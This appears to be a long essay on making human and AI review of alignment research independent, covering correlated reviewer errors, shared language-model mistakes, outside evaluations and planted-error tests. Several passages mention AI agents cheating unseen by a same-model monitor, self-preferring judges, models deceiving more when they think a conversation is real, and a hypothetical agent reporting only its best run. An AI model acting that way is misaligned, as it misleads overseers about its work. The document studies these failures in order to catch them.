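| 0.60 | 30% | 24% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

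These values are only an illustration, because Shi's participants answered questions rather than looking for faults in research. Nobody has measured r for people who review alignment work. At r = 0.60, a second check is still useful because it cuts missed errors from 40% to 30%. But a team that assumed the checks were independent would expect about half as many missed errors as there are.

Checkers' misses can be correlated even when they work separately. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and Ana and Ben each miss 10% of those, while the other half are hard, and each misses 70%. Each misses 40% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones. Together they miss 25% of all errors, compared with 16% if their misses were independent overall, and the correlation between their misses is 0.375. The correlation can also be negative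 if each is strong where the other is weak, and then they miss less than 16% together.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers' lists can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose Ana finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, with 6 in common. Ben found half of the errors Ana found. If he also found half of all errors, there are 20 in total. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6. Together they found 16 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain unseen.

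The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With 5 errors in common, the estimated total would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes Ben is as likely to find an error that Ana missed as one that she found. Suppose the analysis contained 30 errors. If Ana found 12 and Ben independently found 10, they would have about 4 in common, and the method would correctly estimate a total of about 30. But if they both notice the same obvious faults, they might have 6 in common. They would then believe that 4 errors remained when there were 14. Sharing more blind spots makes their lists overlap more, so the review appears closer to finished.

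### Programs written separately

Software engineers had hoped to get independent checks by having several teams each write a version of the same program. In N-version programming, all the versions run on the same input and the system uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

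Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested version.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs.

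About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs because of this, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and ordinary tests may remove the faults that only one programmer makes and leave the shared ones. If so, most of the errors left in a paper that has passed several routine checks may be ones that the next reviewer is also likely to miss.

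Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. Forty years after the experiment, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with AI agents in place of students. The agents produced 69 programs, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests.

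Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different company's agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and had each failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

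Voting still helped, but only against faults the programs did not share. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 131. More than half of the single-program average, though, comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which any two better programs could outvote. When two of the three programs had the circle fault, the third could not outvote them, and such groups still failed on 419 inputs.

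### Two people watching one machine

Unlike the programmers, who worked apart, members of a flight crew watch the same instruments and automated aids. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether two people catch more of an aid's errors than one, comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone on simulated flights. The aid was meant to display a message whenever an event needed a response, but it failed to do so six times and gave a wrong instruction six other times. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

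According to Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If the two partners had watched independently, a pair would have missed less than half as many unannounced events as a person alone, and an experiment of this size should have detected that difference.

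Reliance on the aid probably explains much of this. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six such events, while students who had never had one missed only 0.18. If two people wait for the same message to alert them to an event, both will miss the event when the message doesn't appear.

The second student was also busy with 75 multiplication problems, and only the first student could press the buttons. A reviewer with nothing else to do might have caught more. Explaining these errors to participants beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59 on average, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but it didn't help them notice events the aid didn't announce. Telling participants they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect on either kind of error.

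### Errors that language models share

A team might try to avoid this problem by asking several AI models instead of one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time.

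Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, and that more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both gave the right answer would appear to share an error if the key was wrong. The study also used models to grade one another. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer.

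*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Adding more judges would help little, because the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1 divided by the average correlation, which is about 2.56 here.

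*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a value of 3.51 for a panel of ten judges, which applies even when all ten agree. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Confidence doesn't reliably expose them either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though the sample was too small to show that this happened more often than chance.

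Choosing models that differ from one another can reduce the problem a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected groups of five models whose writing differed in both structure and meaning. When these groups voted, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best of them answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors explain only part of the gap between 84.3% and 98.4%, because some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses and weaker models lowered the vote's accuracy.

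A reviewer's errors can also be correlated with the author's. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier studies in which models rated their own and related models' output above other models' work. Some of that output may have been better, but that doesn't explain Hong's November 2026 tests at Epoch AI, in which models preferred their own output to better human work.

A model that reviews its own paper may approve of the choices that led to its mistakes, and a second copy of the model may do the same. The monitor in Chen's experiment was a copy of the agents' own model, which is one reason it could have missed some cheating.

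### Two researchers and one assistant

Delegation can make people's errors more alike even if they never discuss their reviews. In Shi's observational comparison, the errors of people with AI help were more like the model's. The correlation, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.4 without help, 0.62 when people saw candidate answers, and 0.68 when the model divided up the question. If two people both adopt some of the model's judgement, their errors will also become more like each other's.

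Suppose Ana and Ben each still miss 40% of errors when they work alone, and their checks are independent, so 16% of errors get past both. They then start using the same assistant, which misses 30% of errors. They both accept the assistant's verdict on four out of five errors and check the rest independently, as before.

Ana and Ben each now miss 32% of errors, so both have become better reviewers. But when the assistant misses an error, each has an 88% chance of missing it too, and there is about a 77% chance that both will. Together they now miss about 24% of all errors, about 50% more than before. If the team tested Ana and Ben separately, it would find that each had improved but not that the pair had become worse.

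Their lists could also be misleading. If Ana again finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, but 9 are the same because the assistant suggested them to both, the estimated total is about 13. Together they have already found 13, so no errors seem to remain. The team's directory would also list two checkers for the analysis, although most of what each found came from the assistant.

Reviewers who rely on the same report can miss the same error, even if they don't share an AI assistant. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into logs of AI agents working with patients' health records, then asked six AI judges to find them. Some errors, such as skipping a required laboratory check, left the agent's final answer unchanged. Judges that saw only that answer could not tell these faulty logs from correct ones, and adding more judges would not have helped, because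 the answer contained no trace of the error.

### What an AI reviewer can still add

People also share blind spots, and an AI reviewer may catch errors they all miss. In Shi's study, unaided people were wrong and Claude Sonnet was right on 15.5% of all items, or about two-fifths of the items people got wrong. OpenAI's critic also caught bugs that the company's contractors had missed. In such cases, the AI may contribute knowledge that another similar person would not have.

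Shi's correlations also suggest that a person and a model make a better pair than two models. If someone could always choose the better of a pair's two answers, which nobody can yet do, a person and a model would have scored three to four points higher on the test questions than the two models.

How much Ana and Ben's assistant helps depends on how they use it. If it had checked the work separately, and its misses had been unrelated to theirs, all three would have missed only 4.8% of the errors (40% × 40% × 30%). Complete independence is unrealistic, but 4.8% is far below the 24% they missed when they both relied on its verdicts.

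Ghafouri's results also show the value of adding a different kind of check. With access to the agents' full records, a majority of the six judges caught 87% of the inserted errors. Combining the six barely improved on the best single judge at distinguishing faulty records from correct ones, because their errors largely overlapped. A fixed-rule program caught 71% on its own, but the program and the judges together caught 97%.

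Both the program and the judges missed 3% of the errors, compared with about 4% expected if they had missed errors independently. The program caught every skipped laboratory check but missed every wrong drug or test code, while the judges' majority caught all the wrong codes. Ghafouri designed both the rules and the errors, so the program probably did better than it would on unanticipated errors. Even so, adding the program helped more than combining the judges did, although it was worse than them overall, because it missed different errors.

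## How to arrange a review so that it stays independent

A second checker may add very little if they start from the first checker's answer. Hospitals have tested this more than research groups have. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines, and the second nurse should work out the drug and dose alone before they compare answers.

### When a second check becomes a ritual

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Of these doses, 3,563 required a double check, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5% the check was primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

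Doses that got a required double check were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses that got an incomplete check or none. The margin of error runs from about a third lower odds of an error to a fifth higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Nurses almost always did the required check but hardly ever did it independently, so the study can't show whether independent checks work.

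Trials suggest that a second nurse can help catch medication errors. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviewed the research and found one randomised trial, in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency. Every pair of nurses who double-checked noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who single-checked. Only 33% of the pairs and 9% of those who single-checked noticed a wrong dose for the patient's weight. A nurse can see a wrong vial by looking, but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and still found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm.

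Armitage (2008) interviewed hospital staff about why double checks fail. The staff described deferring to senior colleagues, feeling less responsible because somebody else was checking, working automatically and lacking time. A research reviewer who reads an AI's verdict before the paper is in the same position as the primed nurse and has most of the same reasons to agree.

### Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's

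The simplest remedy is for reviewers to read the question and the method, then write down a verdict or a predicted result, with a reason, before opening the AI's review. If they change their verdict afterwards, they note why.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether the way an AI's suggestions are presented affects how often people accept wrong ones. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, people chose an ingredient before they saw the suggestion and could then revise their choice. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to ask for it. Together, these three designs made people accept fewer wrong suggestions than designs that simply displayed the suggestion with an explanation or a confidence level. People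 gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so reviewers may stop using them if the team makes them optional.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice affects professionals too, though not always usefully. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading first took no longer, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer evidently made them more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

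Scientific journals have tried a related arrangement called the Registered Report, in which reviewers accept or reject a study on its question and method before anyone has collected the data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 such reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, but that probably can't explain the whole gap. This comparison is about committing before seeing results, and nobody has run one on committing before seeing an AI's advice.

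A reviewer who records a verdict first gives up the shortcut of starting from a summary. This method fails if the abstract has already revealed the result, or if the reviewer writes a phrase like "seems plausible", which fits any outcome. A numerical verdict is harder to reinterpret later.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An AI assistant can also help without the reviewer seeing its opinion. It finds the relevant passages, log entries or raw answers, and the team hides its label, confidence and reasoning. The reviewer then decides what the evidence shows.

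Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, varied what an AI assistant showed people who were checking facts in AI-written text. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and label, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. An earlier experiment by Si and colleagues (2023) with 80 online workers found a similar difference. People who read a model's explanations were faster than people who used search results and about as accurate overall, but they followed the explanations too often when these were wrong. Showing both was no better than showing the search results alone.

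Hiding only part of the model's opinion may not be enough. Shi and colleagues hid its confidence but still showed raters a rationale for each candidate answer, and the raters corrected fewer of the model's errors.

The main added burden is time, since reading evidence takes longer than reading a conclusion. The review also depends on whoever selects the evidence. If an assistant overlooks a line of code, it won't show that line to the reviewer, who has no way to tell that it is missing. A team can reduce this risk by adding a random sample of raw material to the assistant's selection, but this doesn't help when the problem is that nobody ran a necessary experiment.

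### Testing on data the agents never touched

If a claim includes a number, someone who didn't produce the claim can test it on new data. That person collects the data, stores them where the agents can't access them, writes down what result would count as success, and then runs the finished method once.

Wen and colleagues did part of this when they moved two of their agents' weak-teacher methods from chat data to mathematics and programming, adjusting settings but not adding or removing components. One method failed on programming. It relied heavily on the student model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics. The test on new data therefore showed that the method works only when those guesses are good enough, which could not be seen from the original score.

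The agents' shortcuts also worked on harder questions from the same kind of source, so those questions would not have been an adequate test. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several domains to work on and then testing the results on entirely new datasets.

A lower score on new data can be hard to interpret, though. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original instructions to build a new test set for the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attribute the fall mainly to slightly harder images. Another possible explanation is that researchers had spent years fitting their models to the old test, but the models kept roughly the same ranking, which is evidence against it. Testing an older method on the same new data helps to separate these explanations.

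New data cost money and become less reliable as a test each time they are reused. If a team tries 20 useless methods on one test, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. New data also can't reveal a fault in the measure, so if the tester uses the agent's scoring program, the result will contain whatever mistakes that program makes.

### Rebuilding the analysis from the written question

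A second person can check the analysis by redoing it from scratch. They receive the written question and the raw data, but not the paper, its numbers or its code. Afterwards, the two analysts compare their results and every choice that led to them.

Experiments in other sciences show how much those choices can matter. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds (0.89 times) to almost triple the odds (2.93 times), and 20 of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same set of brain scans. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and they disagreed about several of the nine hypotheses they tested.

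A single rebuild can therefore show that a conclusion depends on choices the paper presents as obvious. It can't show which analyst chose better, and two careful analysts may disagree without either having made an error. Even if they agree, they may have made the same mistake, as many of the coding agents did when they calculated the wrong circle.

This check takes a lot of work because it repeats the thinking as well as the computing. A team can reduce the work by rebuilding only the analysis that supports the main claim. The person who writes the question also has to avoid copying the fault into it. "Calculate the share of answers the program scored as honest" would reproduce the program's mistakes, but if the question were "find out how often the model told the truth", the second analyst would have to decide what counts as telling the truth.

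### Letting a proof checker handle the formal parts

Some alignment papers contain theorems, or programs that must meet an exact specification. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. The reviewer must still read the definitions, the assumptions and the final statement, and judge whether they match what the paper's authors meant.

Software gives good evidence for the mechanical part. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used random programs to test compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and found more than 325 bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a formally proved core, had some early bugs in its unproved parts, but they found no wrong translations in its newest version after about six years of processor time.

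Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that had formal proofs of correctness, and found 16. Most arose where the proved code met unproved code, because the proof relied on a false assumption about the unproved part.

AI systems can now write many formal proofs, so the main effort is shifting to the work people still do, such as checking definitions. A team can test a formal definition by trying it on simple cases with known answers. If a definition of honesty classifies a model that refuses every question as perfectly honest, the team has found a flaw that a proof checker would not detect. Most claims in alignment research have no formal statement, so this test cannot be used on them.

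### Giving outsiders unpublished material

Everyone inside a company may share its assumptions and its interest in a result, so some developers let outsiders review unpublished evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It also includes Claude's review of the argument, which is only weakly independent because the report is about Claude models.

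In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

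Other reviews had different effects. When METR examined a pilot report in 2025, it obtained further unpublished evidence, which led to changes in both the report and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that another section of a company risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it.

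Preparing material for outside reviewers can itself expose an error. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and had found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap only while assembling files for METR, before METR had looked at anything. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

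Deep access takes a lot of work. METR spent more than eleven weeks assessing how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free model use but no payment.

This access revealed a difference in emphasis between Anthropic's public and internal reports. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version, released in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The internal version gave a central estimate just below double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*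 (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't fully check the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators are not lying, she writes, but not that they made the right judgement calls. Publication would also show which evaluators are too friendly.

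Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is already too friendly. METR is small, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties, which METR discloses, make shared blind spots more likely, but METR's criticism of the risk reports is evidence that it doesn't simply defer. Funding can create a similar problem. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators within its own company, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better.

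A review's independence also depends on its terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader access for METR without a veto. Redactions are limited to narrow categories, and METR may publicly criticise them. These terms let METR publish a critical review, but they don't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement afterwards.

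### One claimed method, six procedures

Suppose an agent reports a training method that cuts a model's deceptive answers from 30% to 12% on a test of 500 questions. The paper has five faults that Ana, Ben and Chloe don't know about:

- The scoring program treats refusals as honest, and the trained model refuses 260 questions, up from 50.
- The agent trained the model 12 times and reported only the best run.
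- Some of the training examples are reworded test questions.
- A theorem in the paper assumes a lie detector that never makes mistakes.
- Every question looks like a test, and the model deceives more when it thinks a conversation is real.

Ben reads the method with the results covered and predicts that deception will fall by about five percentage points. The paper reports a fall of 18. His surprise gives him a reason to ask how many questions the model answered, though it doesn't identify a fault by itself. Among the answered questions, deception fell from 150 of 450 (33%) to 60 of 240 (25%), so the real improvement is at most eight points. He might not have asked if he had predicted a fall of 20.

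Chloe reads 50 randomly chosen answers from the trained model without seeing the agent's labels. About 26 are refusals, which are easy to spot. She cannot learn about the other 11 runs or the reworded questions from these answers.

A colleague on another team then writes 300 new questions and runs the trained model on them once. Deception falls from 30% to 26%, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. This result is compatible with no improvement and rules out the claimed 18 points. The colleague can't yet tell whether the reworded questions, a lucky run or both inflated the original result. Retraining the model from new random starting values would help separate these explanations. If the method had made the model refuse the new questions too, the old scoring program would have hidden those refusals again.

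Ana rebuilds the analysis from the stored answers and the question "Does the method make the model deceive people less often?" Because she has to decide how to treat refusals, she finds that fault independently of Chloe. The answers come from the reported run, so her rebuild can't reveal the selection.

The proof checker accepts the theorem because the proof is correct. Ben reads the formal statement and finds that it assumes a perfect lie detector, but neither his reading nor the proof check is relevant to the experiment.

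Finally, an outside reviewer gets the complete logs, which contain all 12 runs and the program that reworded the questions. The reviewer can find both faults directly if the company hands over the full logs and somebody reads them. The reviewer might also know from records of real use that the company's models behave differently when they suspect a test. The other procedures would not reliably reveal this, because the new questions, like the old ones, look like a test.

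The order keeps one check from influencing another. If Chloe mentions the refusals at lunch, Ben will know about them when he makes his prediction, and so will Ana when she rebuilds the analysis. The team should collect everyone's findings in writing before anyone discusses them.

### How well people have tested each procedure

| Procedure | Best evidence | Tested on research? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict before the AI's | Controlled experiment on meals, small study of radiologists | Only in a related form, Registered Reports |
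| Evidence without a verdict | Experiments on fact-checking | No |
| Data the agents never touched | Rebuilt image benchmark, transfer tests of agents' methods | Yes, including alignment |
| Rebuilt analysis | Many teams analysing the same data | Yes, in psychology and neuroscience |
| Proof checker | Intensive testing of proved software | Yes, for formal claims |
| Outside access | Individual reviews with no comparison group | Yes, on safety assessments |

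The two procedures that change what a reviewer sees have been tested in the best experiments on how people use AI advice, but those experiments least resemble research. New data and rebuilt analyses have exposed weaknesses in real studies. Outside access is the only one of the six procedures that people have applied to a whole safety assessment, and the published reviews can't show how many faults the reviewers missed. No one has tested any of the six by planting errors in alignment research and comparing how many errors reviewers catch with and without the procedure.

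A team that can use only one procedure to check a numerical claim should probably choose the test on new data, with its own scoring program, because that result depends least on whether the reviewer has already heard the answer. A judgement such as whether ten papers justify releasing a model can't be tested on new data, so the team has to rely on reviewers who write down their own view first.

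## How a team keeps enough people able to check

Independent review needs people who can do it, so a team that still wants such people in two years has to maintain their abilities between reviews. It can record who understands and has checked each important claim, keep at least two people able to explain every step, set aside time to work without AI, and plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch.

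### A record of claims and checks

The team begins with a decision, such as whether to release a model, and lists the claims that would change the decision if they were false. For each claim, it records who or what produced it, who can explain it unaided, and who checked it. Three entries for the honesty test might look like this:

| Claim | Produced by | Can explain it unaided | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
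| A refusal counts as neither honest nor dishonest | Ana | Ana, Ben | Ben, who read the definition |
| The grading agent disagrees with a person on 3% of answers | Ben, using the March version | Ben | Out of date since the May update |
| The new model was honest in 94% of its answers | Coding agent and grading agent, May versions | Nobody yet | Grading agent, at Chloe's request |

Software can fill in the second column from the agents' logs. A person's name should go in the third column only after they have explained the claim to a colleague without notes or AI, because people who work with AI tend to overrate their understanding. The last column should include what the checker looked at. The team should mark an entry as out of date whenever the model behind it changes.

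Gonzalez and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which AI systems track where information came from and who has which expertise, while people vet the sources and settle unclear cases. They offer this as a design principle and did not test it.

Some evidence suggests that such tools can backfire. In Gupta and Woolley's 2018 study, *Productivity in an Era of Multi-Teaming*, a dashboard that tracked members' knowledge and specialisms made small teams think together less well and perform worse. Gupta and colleagues cite this result as a caution. The teams were small enough for members to keep track of each other without help, so the harm may not extend to larger teams, where nobody can remember what everyone knows.

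Ana, Ben and Chloe therefore probably don't need a list of each other's expertise, but they do need to know which version of the grading agent Ben tested. They can't learn that by watching each other work. A short list of claims and checks would give them that information without replacing the conversations that teach them about each other.

How the team uses the record also matters. Carnegie Mellon University's *Real-Time Feedback on Metrics of Collaborative Processes Failed to Boost Performance* describes two experiments in which teams of four did an online search-and-rescue task. Live feedback on effort, use of skills and coordination changed how teams behaved but did not improve their performance. Feedback on effort alone made performance worse, because teams focused on effort and neglected coordination. A research team that displayed a running percentage of "claims checked" might likewise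 mark more claims as checked but check them less thoroughly. The researchers suggest well-timed pauses for reflection instead, so a research team could review its record before each major decision rather than continuously.

### Two people for every step

Before Ana's team used agents, at least two people could explain each of the seven steps in the honesty test. Afterwards, this was true of only two steps. If Ben left, nobody could explain how the coding agent runs the test or how the grading agent labels answers.

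Software projects often depend on very few people, even without AI. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino et al., 2016) estimated how many developers would have to leave each of 133 popular open-source projects before it was in serious trouble. For 65% of the projects, the estimate was one or two. The estimates are based on who wrote the code, so they may miss people who understand code they didn't write.

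Knowledge becomes concentrated partly because it is efficient to give each task to whoever does it best. Gupta's thesis, *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence* (2022), includes a computer simulation of six workers who pass tasks to one another. A worker's skill grows with use and declines after 30 time steps without it. When the workers know who is good at what, they become specialists and remain so. Gupta chose the rates of learning and forgetting, so the simulation can't show how quickly this happens in a real team. But a team that assigned tasks this way would send every scoring problem to Ana until nobody else could solve one.

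A team that rotates its work chooses to give up some of this efficiency. Once a quarter, Chloe could take over the scoring from Ana for one study. She would do part of it by hand and direct the agent for the rest while Ana watched, then explain the whole step to the team. Navigation crews got this kind of overlap because newcomers moved from one job to the next. Chloe will be slower than Ana at first. Her colleagues may also keep taking scoring questions to Ana out of habit, so they should agree at the handover who will answer them. Nobody seems to have tested whether rotation helps research teams catch more errors.

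The evidence for explaining work aloud is better. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices and then to write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Chi and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting self-explanations improves understanding*, had school students read a text about blood circulation. Students prompted to explain each sentence to themselves learned more than students who read the text twice.

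However, someone can give a fluent explanation by repeating an agent's summary. A colleague can guard against this by asking a question the summary doesn't answer, such as how the 94% score would have changed if the agent had kept the 100 answers it discarded. Someone who understands the analysis will know that the change depends on how many of those 100 answers were honest.

### Regular work without AI

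Airline pilots have supervised automated systems for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested how well 16 of them could still fly by hand, using a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the plane fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

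Physical control can also suffer without practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach manually in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The study didn't track changes in individual pilots' skill over time, but it suggests that long experience doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

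In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert after finding an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of automated flight systems could make pilots slower to recover when something goes wrong. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, and to emphasise manual flying in training. Three years later, government auditors reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. A research team that encourages its members to do some work without AI should therefore record each session, or it may not notice when the sessions stop.

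In such a session, Ben would switch off AI, rebuild a step he is responsible for checking, and compare his result with the agent's. This also provides an independent check on part of a real study, so some of the time still contributes to research.

Casner's pilot study suggests that Ben should spend most of the session deciding what to measure, choosing the next analysis and looking for signs that something is broken. Typing familiar code is probably closer to the control skills that the pilots kept. This is only an analogy, because nobody has measured how quickly alignment researchers lose either kind of skill or how much practice would preserve it. The team could start in a calm week with half a day per person every two weeks, and adjust if people struggle.

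### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

None of these practices shows how many errors the reviewers catch. Airports have the same problem with baggage screening, because real weapons and bombs are so rare that a screener's normal work reveals little about how many of them the screener would find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of bags that contain a threat well below 1%.

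Many airports therefore use software that inserts an X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener notices the weapon and then reveals that it was a test. Under European rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must get more training and pass an exam before they return to work.

A research team can do something similar. A colleague who will not review the work copies a real analysis, introduces one fault and records it privately. The colleague puts the copy among genuine analyses, and the reviewers check them all with their usual tools. Once the reviewers have recorded their verdicts, the colleague reveals the fault and removes the copy so that nobody cites it in a safety assessment. Reviewers should know that some errors are planted but not which ones. The team also needs to keep the reviewers' AI assistants away from the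 original, because the assistants could find the fault by comparing the two versions.

If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 86%. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 50% would catch 14 or more about 6% of the time, and those with a true rate of 85% would catch 14 or fewer about 7% of the time. If the reviewers caught 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

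Small tests are even worse at revealing a decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 55% in the share of errors caught, a team would need about 160 planted errors before the fall and another 160 after it. Giving the same 20 errors to three reviewers produces 60 verdicts, but they are less informative than verdicts on 60 different errors because all three reviewers may miss the same hard ones. Several teams could pool their results if they planted similar errors. A single team can still learn from each miss, even in a small test.

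The test also needs analyses without faults. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the team has to count false alarms as well.

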